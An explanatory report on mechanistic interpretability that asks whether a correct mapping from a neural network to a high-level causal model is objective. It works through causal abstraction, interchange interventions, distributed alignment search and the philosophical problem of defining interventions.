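# Whether a correct mapping from a neural network to a high-level causal model is objective

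## Networks, causal models and what objective can mean

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by finding a simpler procedure inside it. Researchers in the field say that a network "implements" an algorithm, or that some part of it "represents" a quantity, such as the sentiment of a sentence. Each such claim relies on a mapping, a rule that assigns states of the network to values in the simpler procedure. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about what makes a mapping correct. Some think its correctness is a fact about the network, while others think it depends partly on the mappings, procedures and purposes the researcher starts with.

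Suppose a network receives six objects in three consecutive pairs. It should output yes if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs does too, and no otherwise. One researcher examines a middle layer and concludes that it holds two intermediate results: whether the first and middle pairs both match, and whether the middle and last pairs both match. On her account, the network outputs yes if either result is true. Her colleague examines the same layer and concludes that it holds two different results: whether the middle pair matches, and whether at least one of the outer pairs does. On his account, the network outputs yes if both results are true. By the distributive law of logic, the two procedures always give the same output, but their intermediate results differ. When only the middle pair matches, for example, both of her results are false and one of his is true.

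Each researcher tests the account by altering the layer and checking whether the answer changes as the procedure predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, trained networks on this task and ran such tests for both procedures. With a flexible enough mapping, both scored almost perfectly at every layer. When the mappings had to be linear (roughly, rotations of the layer), his procedure did better, and hers fell towards chance, 50 per cent, in the later layers. In a much smaller network, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found two procedures with perfect scores. Is one of the two researchers wrong?

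### Activations, layers and weights

A neural network takes a list of numbers as input and performs a long series of arithmetic operations on it. The six objects above are given as 24 numbers, four for each object. A unit in the network multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the unit's *activation*. One common function, ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Units that receive the same numbers form a *layer*, and the activations of one layer are the input to the next. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the activations vary with the input. The six-object network has three layers of 24 units each between its input and its output. Large language models have far more weights and include other kinds of layer, but they also turn lists of numbers into other lists of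 numbers.

Anyone with a copy of the network can inspect all of this, but it explains very little. Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that one could in principle write down a whole language model as a single giant mathematical function. That description would be complete but useless for explaining why the model behaves as it does in a particular context. An explanation needs a coarser description, with parts that a person can name and whose effects on one another they can follow.

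### A circuit for "same" and "different"

A standard example in this field is the hierarchical equality task. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or both contain mismatched ones. The answer is yes for two squares next to two smiling faces, and also for a square and a triangle next to a smile and a frown, because both pairs are mismatched. The answer is no for two squares next to a smile and a frown. The task comes from psychology, where researchers use it to test abstract thought because the subject has to judge a relation between relations. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, while other primates and pigeons have not shown success. Two-year-old children succeed with some symbolic help.

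The obvious procedure is to compare the first pair, compare the second pair, and then compare the two verdicts. Geiger, Harding and Icard write it as a small circuit, M, with four inputs A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. Its only kind of gate is XNOR, which returns 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 when they are not:

- B1 = XNOR(A1, A2)
- B2 = XNOR(A3, A4)
- C = XNOR(B1, B2)

On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair matches, so B1 is 1. The second pair does not match, so B2 is 0. B1 and B2 differ, so C is 0 and the answer is no.

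M is a *causal model*, which consists of a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a rule for each variable that computes its value from the values of other variables, called its "parents". The inputs have no parents, so their rules are constants, and overwriting those constants gives the model a new input. Running the model means computing values forward from the inputs, which gives exactly one result as long as the rules contain no loops. The model is called "causal" because its rules have a direction, so changing A3 can change B2 but not the reverse.

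A neural network fits this definition as it stands. The activations are the variables, and each unit's weighted sum, followed by ReLU, is its rule. Geiger, Harding and Icard give a network of thirteen variables that solves the same task as M. It has four inputs x1 to x4, two layers of four units (here h and g) and one output y:

- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
- h3 = max(0, x3 − x4), h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)
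- g1 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), g2 = max(0, h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)
- g3 = h1 + h2, g4 = h3 + h4
- y = max(0, g1 + g2 − 0.99·g3 − 0.99·g4)

If x1 and x2 are equal, h1 and h2 are both zero; otherwise, one of them is positive. Together, h1 and h2 correspond to B1, and h3 and h4 correspond to B2. The output y is zero when the answer is yes and slightly above zero when it is no. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the same formula for a larger hand-built network, and the minus signs in the last line follow that paper. With plus signs, two mismatched pairs would wrongly get a no. In a trained network, by contrast, the intermediate results usually overlap in the same units, and a mapping has to separate them.

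Researchers can measure and manipulate the parts of a neural network "with perfect precision and accuracy", as Geiger and colleagues put it in the 2023 paper. They can read any activation, replace it with another number and run the rest of the network again on the same input, as often as their computing budget allows. Brains, economies and the weather also consist of many small interacting parts, but nobody can record all of those parts, let alone set them at will. Two neuroscientists with rival accounts of one brain area can therefore hope to settle their disagreement with better electrodes. Better instruments wouldn't help the two researchers with the six-object network, because they can already measure and change every part of it exactly.

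### Overriding a variable

Researchers alter the network because observing its activations doesn't show which information it uses. In probing, an older method that relies on observation alone, the researcher trains a separate classifier to predict some property from the activations. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With the right apparatus, one might work out the word from the ripples, but that would be no evidence that the pond represents the word. A probe can similarly find information in a layer even if the rest of the network never uses it. Outputs alone don't reveal the network's internal structure either. A lookup table with sixteen rows gives the same output as M for every input, but it contains nothing that corresponds to B1.

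An *intervention* overrides a variable's rule and lets the rest of the model run. A *hard intervention*, the basic case, fixes the variable to a constant. Suppose M runs again on 1, 1, 0, 1 with B2 fixed at 1. A3 and A4 still differ, but B2 no longer depends on them. C now compares 1 with 1, and the answer changes to yes.

An *interchange intervention* is a hard intervention whose value comes from another run. The researcher runs the model on a source input, records the value of one variable, and fixes that variable to the recorded value while running the model on a base input. Let the base again be 1, 1, 0, 1 and the source be 1, 0, 0, 0. On the source, B1 is 0 because the first pair is mismatched. With B1 fixed to 0, the base run compares 0 with 0 and outputs yes, although the model outputs no on both inputs without the intervention. The matching operation on the network copies h1 and h2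 from the source run into the base run.

| Run | Inputs | B1 | B2 | C | h1 to h4 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 (no) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01 (no) |
| Base, B2 fixed at 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (yes) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 (yes) |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 (no) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 (no) |
| Base, B1 from source | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (yes) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 (yes) |

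Circuit and network agree in every row. The last row is the most informative, since neither input on its own would have produced a yes. The *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of matched interchange interventions after which the circuit and the network give the same output. The two researchers who studied the six-object network got nearly the same IIA. A practical advantage of interchange interventions is that they only use values the network itself produces on some input, whereas a hard intervention can set an activation to any number, including numbers that no input would produce.

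### Four senses of "objective"

People who call a mapping objective, or deny that it is, may mean quite different things by "objective". The literature has no settled terms for these meanings, so the four names below are this report's own working labels.

An investigator can re-express a layer's activations in other coordinates without losing information, much as a street map with a tilted grid still locates every street. An invertible recoding of this kind is called a *translation*, and the set of translations the investigator allows is the *admissible class*. This class might contain only linear translations or every invertible function.

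*Determinacy* is the most modest of the four. It holds if facts about the network settle whether a given mapping is correct, once the network, the high-level model and the admissible class are fixed. In the table above, whether copying h1 and h2 from the source brings y down to zero does not depend on anyone's opinion. Mappings that score just short of perfect are harder to judge, because someone has to decide how many failures a correct mapping may have.

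A mapping is *unique* if no other combination of model and mapping passes, apart from relabellings. For example, swapping 0 and 1 throughout the account of B1 and adjusting the rule for C to match would not make a new explanation. Méloux and colleagues call the corresponding property identifiability, after the statistical term for data that single out one set of parameter values. They count two explanations as incompatible if both address the same behaviour and simplify it in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By that standard the two researchers' accounts are incompatible, even though a layer of 24 numbers might well hold all four of their intermediate results.

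*Privilege* holds if the network determines which class of translations to allow. Linear mappings favoured one of the two researchers and flexible mappings hardly favoured either, so it matters who or what chooses the class. The favoured researcher has the better account if something in the way the network works makes linear mappings the right ones, but if the investigator merely prefers them, the researcher's lead is a product of that preference. Geiger and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, define implementation relative to a "suitable" class of translations, and they expect that the right restriction may differ between kinds of system and sets of tasks.

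The last sense, *purpose-independence*, holds if the verdict on a mapping does not depend on what the investigator wants to know. One investigator may want to steer the network's answers on familiar inputs, while another may want to predict its behavior on unfamiliar ones. Geiger and colleagues think that a mapping can be useful for control and still predict new cases poorly, and that claims about implementation are tied to explanatory aims. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic stance on which several explanations can coexist if each is useful for prediction or control.

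The map of an underground railway shows how something can be objective in some of these senses but not others. By convention, the map must put the stations in the right order and show where lines meet, but may distort distances. Given that convention, the map's correctness is determinate, and a missing interchange is a mistake whatever the passengers think. The map is not unique, because a map with every station and one with only the interchanges can both be free of error. On the face of it, nothing about the tunnels requires that connections should count and distances should not. People with different purposes may also assume different conventions. A passenger who has to change trains will call the map accurate, while an engineer about to dig a deep basement will call it dangerously wrong. They agree on the facts about the tunnels, and would probably give the same verdict if someone stated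 the convention. Whether the map is correct therefore depends on purpose only when the convention is left open.

The temperature of a gas summarises the motion of its molecules, but pressure and density summarise the same gas just as correctly. There is still a fair argument that temperature is privileged regardless of anyone's interests, because it determines which way heat passes between two bodies. If that is right, one summary can be privileged even when others are equally correct.

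## When part of a network realises a variable

Part of a network *realises* a high-level variable if it plays the role of that variable under a correct mapping. In the small network above, for example, the units h1 and h2 together realise B1, the variable in circuit M that records whether the first two inputs are equal. Researchers have proposed several tests for this relation. Some are so loose that unrelated systems pass them, and others are so strict that trained networks rarely do.

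### Reading off a value

The loosest test is correlation. A unit passes if an observer can tell the variable's value from the unit's activation. Probes are used to test this. For example, g3, in the second layer of the small network, adds h1 and h2, so on binary inputs it is 0 when the first pair matches and 1 when it doesn't. A probe on g3 alone predicts B1 correctly on all sixteen inputs.

However, g3 does not match B1 under interchange interventions. Let the base input be 0, 0, 0, 0 and the source input be 0, 1, 0, 0. Copying B1 from the source gives M one mismatched pair and one matched pair, so M outputs no. Copying g3 from the source leaves g1, g2 and g4 at zero, so the network's output y is max(0, −0.99) = 0, which means yes. The outputs differ because g1 and g2 also depend on the first pair, and they still have their values from the base input.

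There are 256 combinations of base and source. Copying g3 gives the right answer in 160 of them, an IIA of 62.5 per cent. Even this figure overstates how well copying g3 works, because in half of the combinations the base and the source agree on B1 and the copy changes nothing. In the other 128, the answer is right only 32 times. Copying h1 and h2 together gives the right answer in all 256.

Geiger, Harding and Icard set three conditions for a state to represent a property in a given task. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first condition.

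### Two routes to the same state

Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a single cause of heart disease, and experiments gave conflicting results on whether raising it did harm. The total is the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol, which have opposite effects on the heart, so two diets can raise it by the same amount and have opposite results. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) uses this case to motivate *exact transformation*, a condition that two causal models must meet to count as consistent descriptions of one system.

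Let L be the low-level model and H the high-level model. The condition involves two maps. The first, τ, takes each complete state of L to a complete state of H. The second, ω, takes interventions on L to interventions on H. Write L_i for L under the intervention i, and Run for the state that a model reaches once it has run. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

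τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

The left side is the state we get by intervening on the low-level model, letting it run, and converting the result into high-level terms. The right side is the state we get by converting the intervention first and then running the high-level model. The two states must be the same. Total cholesterol fails this test because both diets convert into the same high-level intervention but lead to different outcomes.

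Every state and intervention of H must also have at least one counterpart in L. ω must preserve order, so if one low-level intervention extends another by fixing more variables, the same must hold for their high-level counterparts. The original definition also allows for chance, so it compares probability distributions rather than single states. A neural network without randomness needs only the simpler form above, which Geiger, Harding and Icard use.

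Rubenstein and colleagues introduced exact transformation as a test of consistency and did not expect it to identify a single description. They write that there "is no such thing as a 'correct' model", and they give no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations of a system.

Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue in *Abstracting Causal Models* that the condition is far too easy to meet. In one example, two models each have binary variables X1 and X2. In the first model X2 copies X1, while in the second neither variable affects the other. Suppose we may intervene on the first model only by setting X1, and on the second only by setting both variables to the same value. If ω pairs "set X1 to 1" with "set both to 1", and likewise for 0, the two models always end in the same state. Each is then an exact transformation of the other, although X1 causes X2 only in the first. If the only permitted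 intervention is to do nothing, and each model has a single possible input, any two models meet the condition.

This problem arises because the investigator may choose ω freely, so Beckers and Halpern derive it from τ instead. A low-level intervention leaves certain low-level states possible, and τ maps these to a set of high-level states. The intervention has a high-level counterpart only if that set contains exactly the states that some high-level intervention leaves possible. In the example, τ leaves every state as it is, so the low-level intervention "set X1 to 1" can only correspond to the high-level intervention "set X1 to 1", which rules out the false match. The stronger form of their definition also requires every hard intervention on H to have a counterpart in L.

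### Cells and cell maps

*Constructive abstraction* also requires the investigator to sort the low-level variables into separate groups, called cells, with one cell for each high-level variable and one for the low-level variables that the mapping ignores. Each cell except the ignored one has a *cell map*, which matches settings of the cell to values of its high-level variable. Together, the cell maps determine both τ and ω. H is a constructive abstraction of L if this τ and ω form an exact transformation.

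For the small network and the circuit M, Geiger, Harding and Icard use the following cells:

| Variable of M | Cell in the network | Cell map |
|---|---|---|
| A1 to A4 | x1 to x4, one each | same value |
| B1 | h1 and h2 | 1 if they are equal, otherwise 0 |
| B2 | h3 and h4 | 1 if they are equal, otherwise 0 |
| C | y | 1 if y is at most 0, otherwise 0 |
| none | g1 to g4 | ignored |

It takes only a few lines to check that the network computes the right answers. Let a be the distance between x1 and x2, and b the distance between x3 and x4. One of h1 and h2 is always zero and the other equals a, so h1 + h2 = a. In the same way, h3 + h4 = b. In the next layer, g1 + g2 is the distance between a and b, and g3 + g4 is a + b. The output is therefore

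y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

| First pair | Second pair | a | b | \|a − b\| | 0.99(a + b) | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| mismatch | match | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | no |
| match | mismatch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | no |
| mismatch | mismatch | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.98 | 0 | yes |

The weight must be slightly below 1. At exactly 1, the subtraction would cancel the difference in the two middle rows, and the network would output yes for every input.

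Correct answers alone do not make M a constructive abstraction, so consider an interchange intervention on h1 and h2. Let the base be 0, 1, 0, 1, where both pairs are mismatched, and the source 1, 1, 0, 0, where both match. The answer to both is yes. On the source, h1 and h2 are both 0. Copying these values into the base run makes a equal to 0 while b stays at 1, so y is 0.01 and the answer becomes no. The cell maps convert this run into B1 = 1, B2 = 0 and C = 0, which is the left side of the equation. For the right side, ω converts "set h1 and h2 to 0" into "set B1 to 1". Running M on 0, 1, 0, 1 with B1 fixed at 1 also gives B2 = 0 and C = 0, so the two sides are equal.

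This works only for settings of h1 and h2 that some input produces. Suppose a researcher sets both units to 1, which no input can do because x1 cannot be both above and below x2. Because the units are equal, the cell map in the table gives B1 = 1. If the second pair matches, M then outputs yes, but the network outputs 2 − 1.98, or 0.02, which means no. Geiger, Harding and Icard avoid this failure by leaving cell maps undefined for settings that no input produces. Beckers and Halpern require a value for every setting. If activations range over all real numbers, the small network fails their version whatever cell map is used. With h3 at 0.001 and h4 at 0, the network behaves as if the second pair were mismatched when the first pair matches, but matched when the first pair is 0 and 1.

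Requiring separate cells can also rule out sensible high-level descriptions. Beckers and Halpern describe a falling object by its velocity, height and mass at the low level, and by its kinetic and potential energy at the high level. Both energies depend on mass, so the low-level variables can't be divided into a separate cell for each. They expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful notion in practice but keep weaker ones for such cases. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, define a stricter version in which each rule of the high-level model must match a particular piece of the low-level one. They also report that the field has no consensus on which notion suits which situation.

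### Recoding before grouping

Unlike the hand-built network, trained networks tend to spread each piece of information over many units and to use each unit for several pieces, as researchers found in the 1980s. Because of this *distributed coding*, there is often no way to group whole units so that each group realises one variable of the high-level model.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem in a network with two inputs, p and q, that computes "p and q". Its two hidden units, here u and v, are

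- u = 0.94p − 0.34q
- v = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network answers true if u + v is above 1.8, which happens only when p and q are both 1, where the sum is 1.88. Suppose a researcher thinks u realises the first input and v the second. On the base p = 0, q = 1, u is −0.34 and v is 0.94. On the source p = 1, q = 1, u is 0.60. If the researcher is right, copying u from the source into the base run should change the answer to true, since both inputs would then count as 1. But the sum is only 1.54, so the answer stays false.

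The weights of u and v rotate (p, q) by 20 degrees, so rotating (u, v) back by 20 degrees gives two coordinates that equal p and q exactly. If the researcher copies the first of these coordinates from the source and then restores the original rotation, u becomes 0.60 and v becomes 1.28. The sum is 1.88 and the answer is true. Every such swap now works. The two tests use the same network and differ only in the coordinates in which the researcher makes the swap.

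This rotation is a simple translation. In general, a translation recodes the network's variables as a new set. The rules for the new variables undo the recoding, apply the network's own rules and recode the result. A hard intervention on one new variable may be a complicated operation on the old ones. In the example, setting one new coordinate changed both u and v, by amounts that depended on the base input. For some translations the operations are much odder, as in the circuit M* in the next section.

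H is an *abstraction-under-translation* of L, relative to an admissible class of translations, if some translation in the class turns L into a model of which H is a constructive abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose that a system implements a computation if and only if the computation is an abstraction-under-translation of the system, relative to a suitable class. They present this as a precise version of an older idea in philosophy, that to implement a computation is to mirror its causal structure. This test is easier to pass than constructive abstraction, which allows no recoding, and enlarging the class makes it easier still.

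Some plausible cases still fall outside it. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) considers three concepts that lie along three directions in a two-dimensional space. No rotation can give each concept its own coordinate, because the space has only two. The paper's more general framework covers such cases by dropping the requirement that the concepts and the network's states match one to one.

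### Searching for a rotation

Rotating back by 20 degrees was easy because the weights showed the answer. In a trained network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced *distributed alignment search*, or DAS, to find it:

1. Train the network on the task, then freeze its weights.
2. Choose a high-level model, a layer to examine, and how many rotated coordinates each high-level variable should get.
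3. Draw a base input and one or more source inputs. Work out the answer that the high-level model gives after the matching interchange intervention. This answer is the target.
4. Run the network on the same inputs. Rotate the layer's activations, replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and run the remaining layers.
5. Compare the output with the target and adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the error. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times.
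6. Measure the IIA of the final rotation.

Only the rotation changes during the search. The network and the high-level model stay as they were.

In 2023 Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried this on a network with three hidden layers that they had trained on the hierarchical equality task. Each object was a random list of numbers, and the network answered perfectly even for objects that were not in its training data. They tested whether the network, like M, first computes whether each pair matches. In the first layer, the best rotation reached an IIA of 1.00. A search through groups of whole units reached only 0.60, and the arrangement of whole units closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. In the third layer, no rotation did much better than chance (0.50). These figures are the best of three runs, scored on the same examples used to train the rotation.

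The team also tried two other high-level models. One kept only the comparison of the first pair, and it reached 0.99 in the first layer. This model is M without B2, so it is hardly an alternative to M. The other stored the identity of the first object, and it never rose far above chance. Finally, they tried to find a second rotation, within the coordinates for the first comparison, that would isolate the identity of the first object. The results also stayed near chance. They concluded that the network stores the relation between the two objects there, rather than the objects themselves.

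The same check gave a different result for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. "A man is in a taxi" entails "a man is in a car", and adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of entailment. Their high-level model has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. DAS found a perfect match in the ninth of BERT's twelve layers. But a second search, inside the coordinates for word entailment, recovered the identity of a word with an IIA of up to 0.98. These coordinates held the identities of the two words, and later layers could still compute from them whether the first entails the second.

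A variable can therefore get a perfect score before the network has computed it. In the small equality network, for example, copying the inputs x1 and x2 from source to base would also give the right answer every time, even though the network has not yet compared them.

A powerful search might also find matches that reflect the search more than the network. To test this, the team applied DAS to untrained networks with random weights, which answer at chance. The search could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the layer had orders of magnitude more units than the sixteen numbers in the input. The failure in small networks reassured the team that DAS cannot create behaviour from random structure. The success in very wide networks suggests that researchers should compare a high IIA with the IIA that DAS reaches on an untrained network of the same size.

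### What an accuracy of 0.9 means

Exact transformation either holds or fails, and Geiger, Wu and colleagues do not expect it to hold perfectly for networks trained on complex tasks. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore define a graded version, *approximate abstraction*. It needs a measure of how closely two high-level states agree, a probability for each intervention, and a way to summarise the results in one number. If the number is above a chosen cutoff, the high-level model counts as an approximate abstraction. IIA is a special case that uses the average to summarise the results.

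If this part of the network has an IIA of 0.9, the high-level model should predict the network's answer about nine times in ten when a researcher draws new base and source inputs in the same way and copies the part's activations from the source run into the base run. That may be enough for steering the network on familiar inputs.

An IIA of 0.9 is weaker evidence of structure than it sounds. Under the circuit M, with binary inputs drawn evenly, a part of the network with no effect on the output would score 0.5, because half of the swaps leave B1 unchanged. If all the failures fall in the other half, an IIA of 0.9 means the model is wrong about one in five of the swaps that change B1.

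An average also doesn't show which cases fail. The failures might be scattered at random or include every case with one particular object. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern's *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) uses the largest discrepancy instead of the average. When an output can only be right or wrong, one wrong answer then counts as much as a thousand, so a mapping with an IIA of 0.999 does no better than one with 0.9. Even a perfect IIA does not guarantee an exact transformation, because IIA compares only final outputs, while the equation above compares the values of all the high-level variables.

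### Choices left to the investigator

Once every setting of the test is fixed, whether a mapping is correct is determinate in the sense defined earlier. But under the definition, the investigator chooses several of those settings.

One choice is the list of low-level variables. On Geiger, Harding and Icard's account, implementation is a relation between two causal models, so any claim about a physical object has to start with a mathematical description of it. For a neural network, the variables are usually the units. If each layer were treated as a single variable instead, B1 and B2 would have no separate cells. A translation could split the layer up again, so this choice matters less when the class of admissible translations is large.

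The choice of cells is less of a worry, because a claim of implementation needs only one set of cells that works. In DAS the researcher picks the layer and the number of coordinates by hand. The 2023 results ranged from perfect to chance depending on the layer, but the failure in the third layer does not count against the success in the first.

The admissible class matters much more. The trained equality network failed when the researchers could only group whole units and passed when they could rotate the layer first. So whether the network implements M depends on whether the class includes rotations.

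The choice of inputs can also change the result. The small network matches M perfectly on binary inputs. Suppose instead that the inputs can be any real numbers, and that M still checks whether the numbers in each pair are equal. If the first pair differs by 1 and the second by 0.001, both pairs are mismatched and M outputs yes. The network outputs about 0.008, which counts as no. This disagreement occurs whenever one difference is more than 199 times the other and neither is zero. M is therefore no longer a constructive abstraction of the network, even though the weights and the cells are the same as before.

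The last choice is how many failures to tolerate. Suppose a network treats one mismatched pair as if it matched, and so gets the answer wrong. One researcher can say that the network implements M imperfectly and misrepresents that pair. Another can write the exception into the high-level model, which then fits perfectly. Strictly, the network implements the revised model. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that M may still be the better explanation, partly because it is simpler. They add that we seem able to speak of misrepresentation at intermediate steps only if we sometimes prefer the less accurate model. A researcher who accepts only perfect matches has to describe every such mistake as part of the algorithm.

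## What counts as intervening on a high-level variable

One reply to the worry that a mapping reflects the investigator's choices is that interventions constrain those choices. A layer of a network contains so many numbers that some function of them will correlate with almost anything, so an investigator who looks for a pattern can usually find one. It is harder to find a chosen pattern in the effects of an intervention. If copying two activations from one run into another changes the answer from no to yes, it does so regardless of what the investigator hoped to find. On this argument, a mapping that predicts the effects of interventions describes something in the network itself, while one that only fits correlations may not.

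The argument comes from the interventionist account of explanation, which the philosopher James Woodward set out in 2003 and Geiger and colleagues broadly adopt. On this account, we explain an outcome by finding what made a difference to it. The explanation should show what would have happened if things had been different, and how someone could in principle have changed the result. We can predict a storm from a falling barometer, but nobody can start a storm by pushing the needle down, so the barometer doesn't explain the storm.

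Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this thinking to language models that refuse harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, researchers may conclude that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they may conclude that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. They still can't conclude that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new ways of tricking the model. What researchers can find out depends on the interventions available to them. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that can't be told apart by looking, weighing or lifting, but can be with a magnet. They therefore ask researchers to state which class of interventions a claim relies on.

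Testing a mapping by intervention assumes that people can agree on which physical operation sets a high-level variable. They can agree on how to set a single activation, because they only have to overwrite one number. But the network has no number labelled "the first pair matches", so setting that high-level variable requires the mapping that is being tested.

### A circuit with an idle variable

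Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit, M*, which gives the same answers as M. It has the same four inputs and these rules:

- D1 = XNOR(A1, A2)
- D2 = XNOR(XNOR(A1, A2), XNOR(A3, A4))
- C = D2

D2 computes the whole answer from the inputs in one step, and C copies it. No other variable depends on D1.

An observer can still work out B1 and B2 from M*. B1 is D1, and B2 is XNOR(D1, D2). D2 is 1 when the two pairs are alike, so if D1 and D2 are equal, the second pair must match. This recoding loses no information, because B1 and B2 together also determine D2, so it is a translation that turns M* into M.

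Now suppose an experimenter wants to set B1 to 0. In M, this makes C equal to XNOR(0, B2), the opposite of B2. In M*, overwriting D1 with 0 doesn't affect C. If D1 was 1, the overwrite also flips XNOR(D1, D2), which corresponds to B2 in M, so the experimenter has changed both B1 and B2. To change B1 alone, the experimenter must also set D2 to the opposite of B2. Since B2 is XNOR(A3, A4), its opposite is XOR(A3, A4), which is 1 when the two inputs differ. Setting B1 to 0 therefore means fixing D1 at 0 and replacing D2's rule with XOR(A3, A4). The table shows the difference on the input 1, 1, 0, 1.

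| Operation on M* | D1 | D2 | C | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 (no) | 1 | 0 |
| fix D1 at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (no) | 0 | 1 |
| fix D1 at 0, replace D2's rule | 0 | 1 | 1 (yes) | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row agrees with M, which outputs yes on this input when B1 is fixed at 0.

Geiger and colleagues think the claim that M* implements M looks impeccable on a minimal interventionist view. Every intervention on M has a matching operation on M*, and the experimenter can change one variable of M without changing the others. The operation is odd, but so was setting a rotated coordinate in the "p and q" network, which changed both units at once. The experimenter can make the same kind of edit here by reading D1 and D2 and, if D1 is 1, setting it to 0 and flipping D2.

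However, this edit gets its information about the first pair from D1, which M* never uses. Deleting D1 would not change any answers, but the remaining six binary variables could not implement M under any translation, because they have only 64 joint settings and M's seven have 128. Whether the circuit implements M would then depend on a part that has no effect on its answers. Geiger and colleagues are still inclined to say that M* implements M, and they attribute the contrary intuition to our ideas about what makes a good explanation.

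### A test that cannot fail

A critic might fix D1 at 0, see that the answer stays the same, and conclude that M is the wrong account of M*. A defender can reply that the critic also changed B2. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows the consequences that such replies can have.

They imagine a dialogue between Omar and Sofia. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, which tend to rise and fall together, and he wants to know which causes the other. Sofia is sure that A causes B. She predicts that if he sets B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Omar's first attempt doesn't bring B to 5. His second does, but now A is always 1, and Sofia objects that he has intervened on A too. On the third attempt, B is 5 and A has its usual distribution, and Sofia announces that she was right.

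But she counts an action as "setting B to 5" only when the result matches her prediction. Someone who thinks B causes A could do the same. In Omar's original data, A rises by half a unit on average for each unit of B, so this person would expect A to average 2.5 once B is set to 5. They would reject the third attempt on the grounds that it intervened on both A and B.

Jørgensen and colleagues use *interpretation* to mean a rule for deciding which actions count as which interventions. Sofia's interpretation is circular because an action counts as a given intervention exactly when it has the effects that the model predicts for that intervention. Under this interpretation, every causal model that fits the observational data also passes every interventional test.

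It is surprisingly hard to avoid. The paper lists four things one might want from an interpretation:

1. If an action has exactly the effects that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
2. No action counts as two interventions with different predicted effects.
3. Whether an action counts as a given intervention does not depend on which other interventions are on the list.
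4. An action does not count as an intervention if it creates dependencies between variables that the model's diagram rules out.

For any action that has a noticeable effect, only the circular interpretation meets all four conditions. Suppose the action counts as some intervention *d*. The fourth condition requires its results to fit the model's diagram, so some intervention *e*, perhaps one that changes many rules at once, predicts exactly those results. The third lets us add *e* to the list without affecting the status of *d*. The first implies that the action also counts as *e*, so the second requires *d* and *e* to predict the same effects. The action therefore has exactly the effects that the model predicts for *d*, as Sofia would insist.

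Jørgensen and colleagues discuss five interpretations that avoid the circularity, each of which drops at least one condition. One drops the second condition. It counts an action as setting B to 5 if the action overrides B's usual rule, makes B equal 5 and creates no new dependencies, even if it also changes other variables. Omar's second attempt then counts as an intervention and refutes Sofia's model. It would do so even if A really does cause B, so a correct model can fail because of a clumsy experiment.

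Another interpretation starts from the same actions but accepts only the simplest, by some measure of complexity that does not come from the model. In the paper's example, positions 1 to 3 are on the left and 4 to 6 are on the right. Odd positions bring a reward and even ones a penalty. A high-level model that only distinguishes left from right predicts that going left brings a reward two times in three. If the simplest action is the least specific one, "go left" means choosing at random among the three left positions, and the model is correct. If the simplest action is the shortest walk, "go left" means going to position 2, the nearest. That always brings a penalty, so the model is false.

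In an appendix, Jørgensen and colleagues argue that causal abstraction has a related problem. Since ω only links interventions on one model to interventions on another, we have to know which low-level intervention an action is before we can say whether it sets a high-level variable. This seems to require a still lower-level model, and so on without end. They allow that artificial neural networks are an exception, because a network literally is a causal model and nobody doubts what it means to set an activation.

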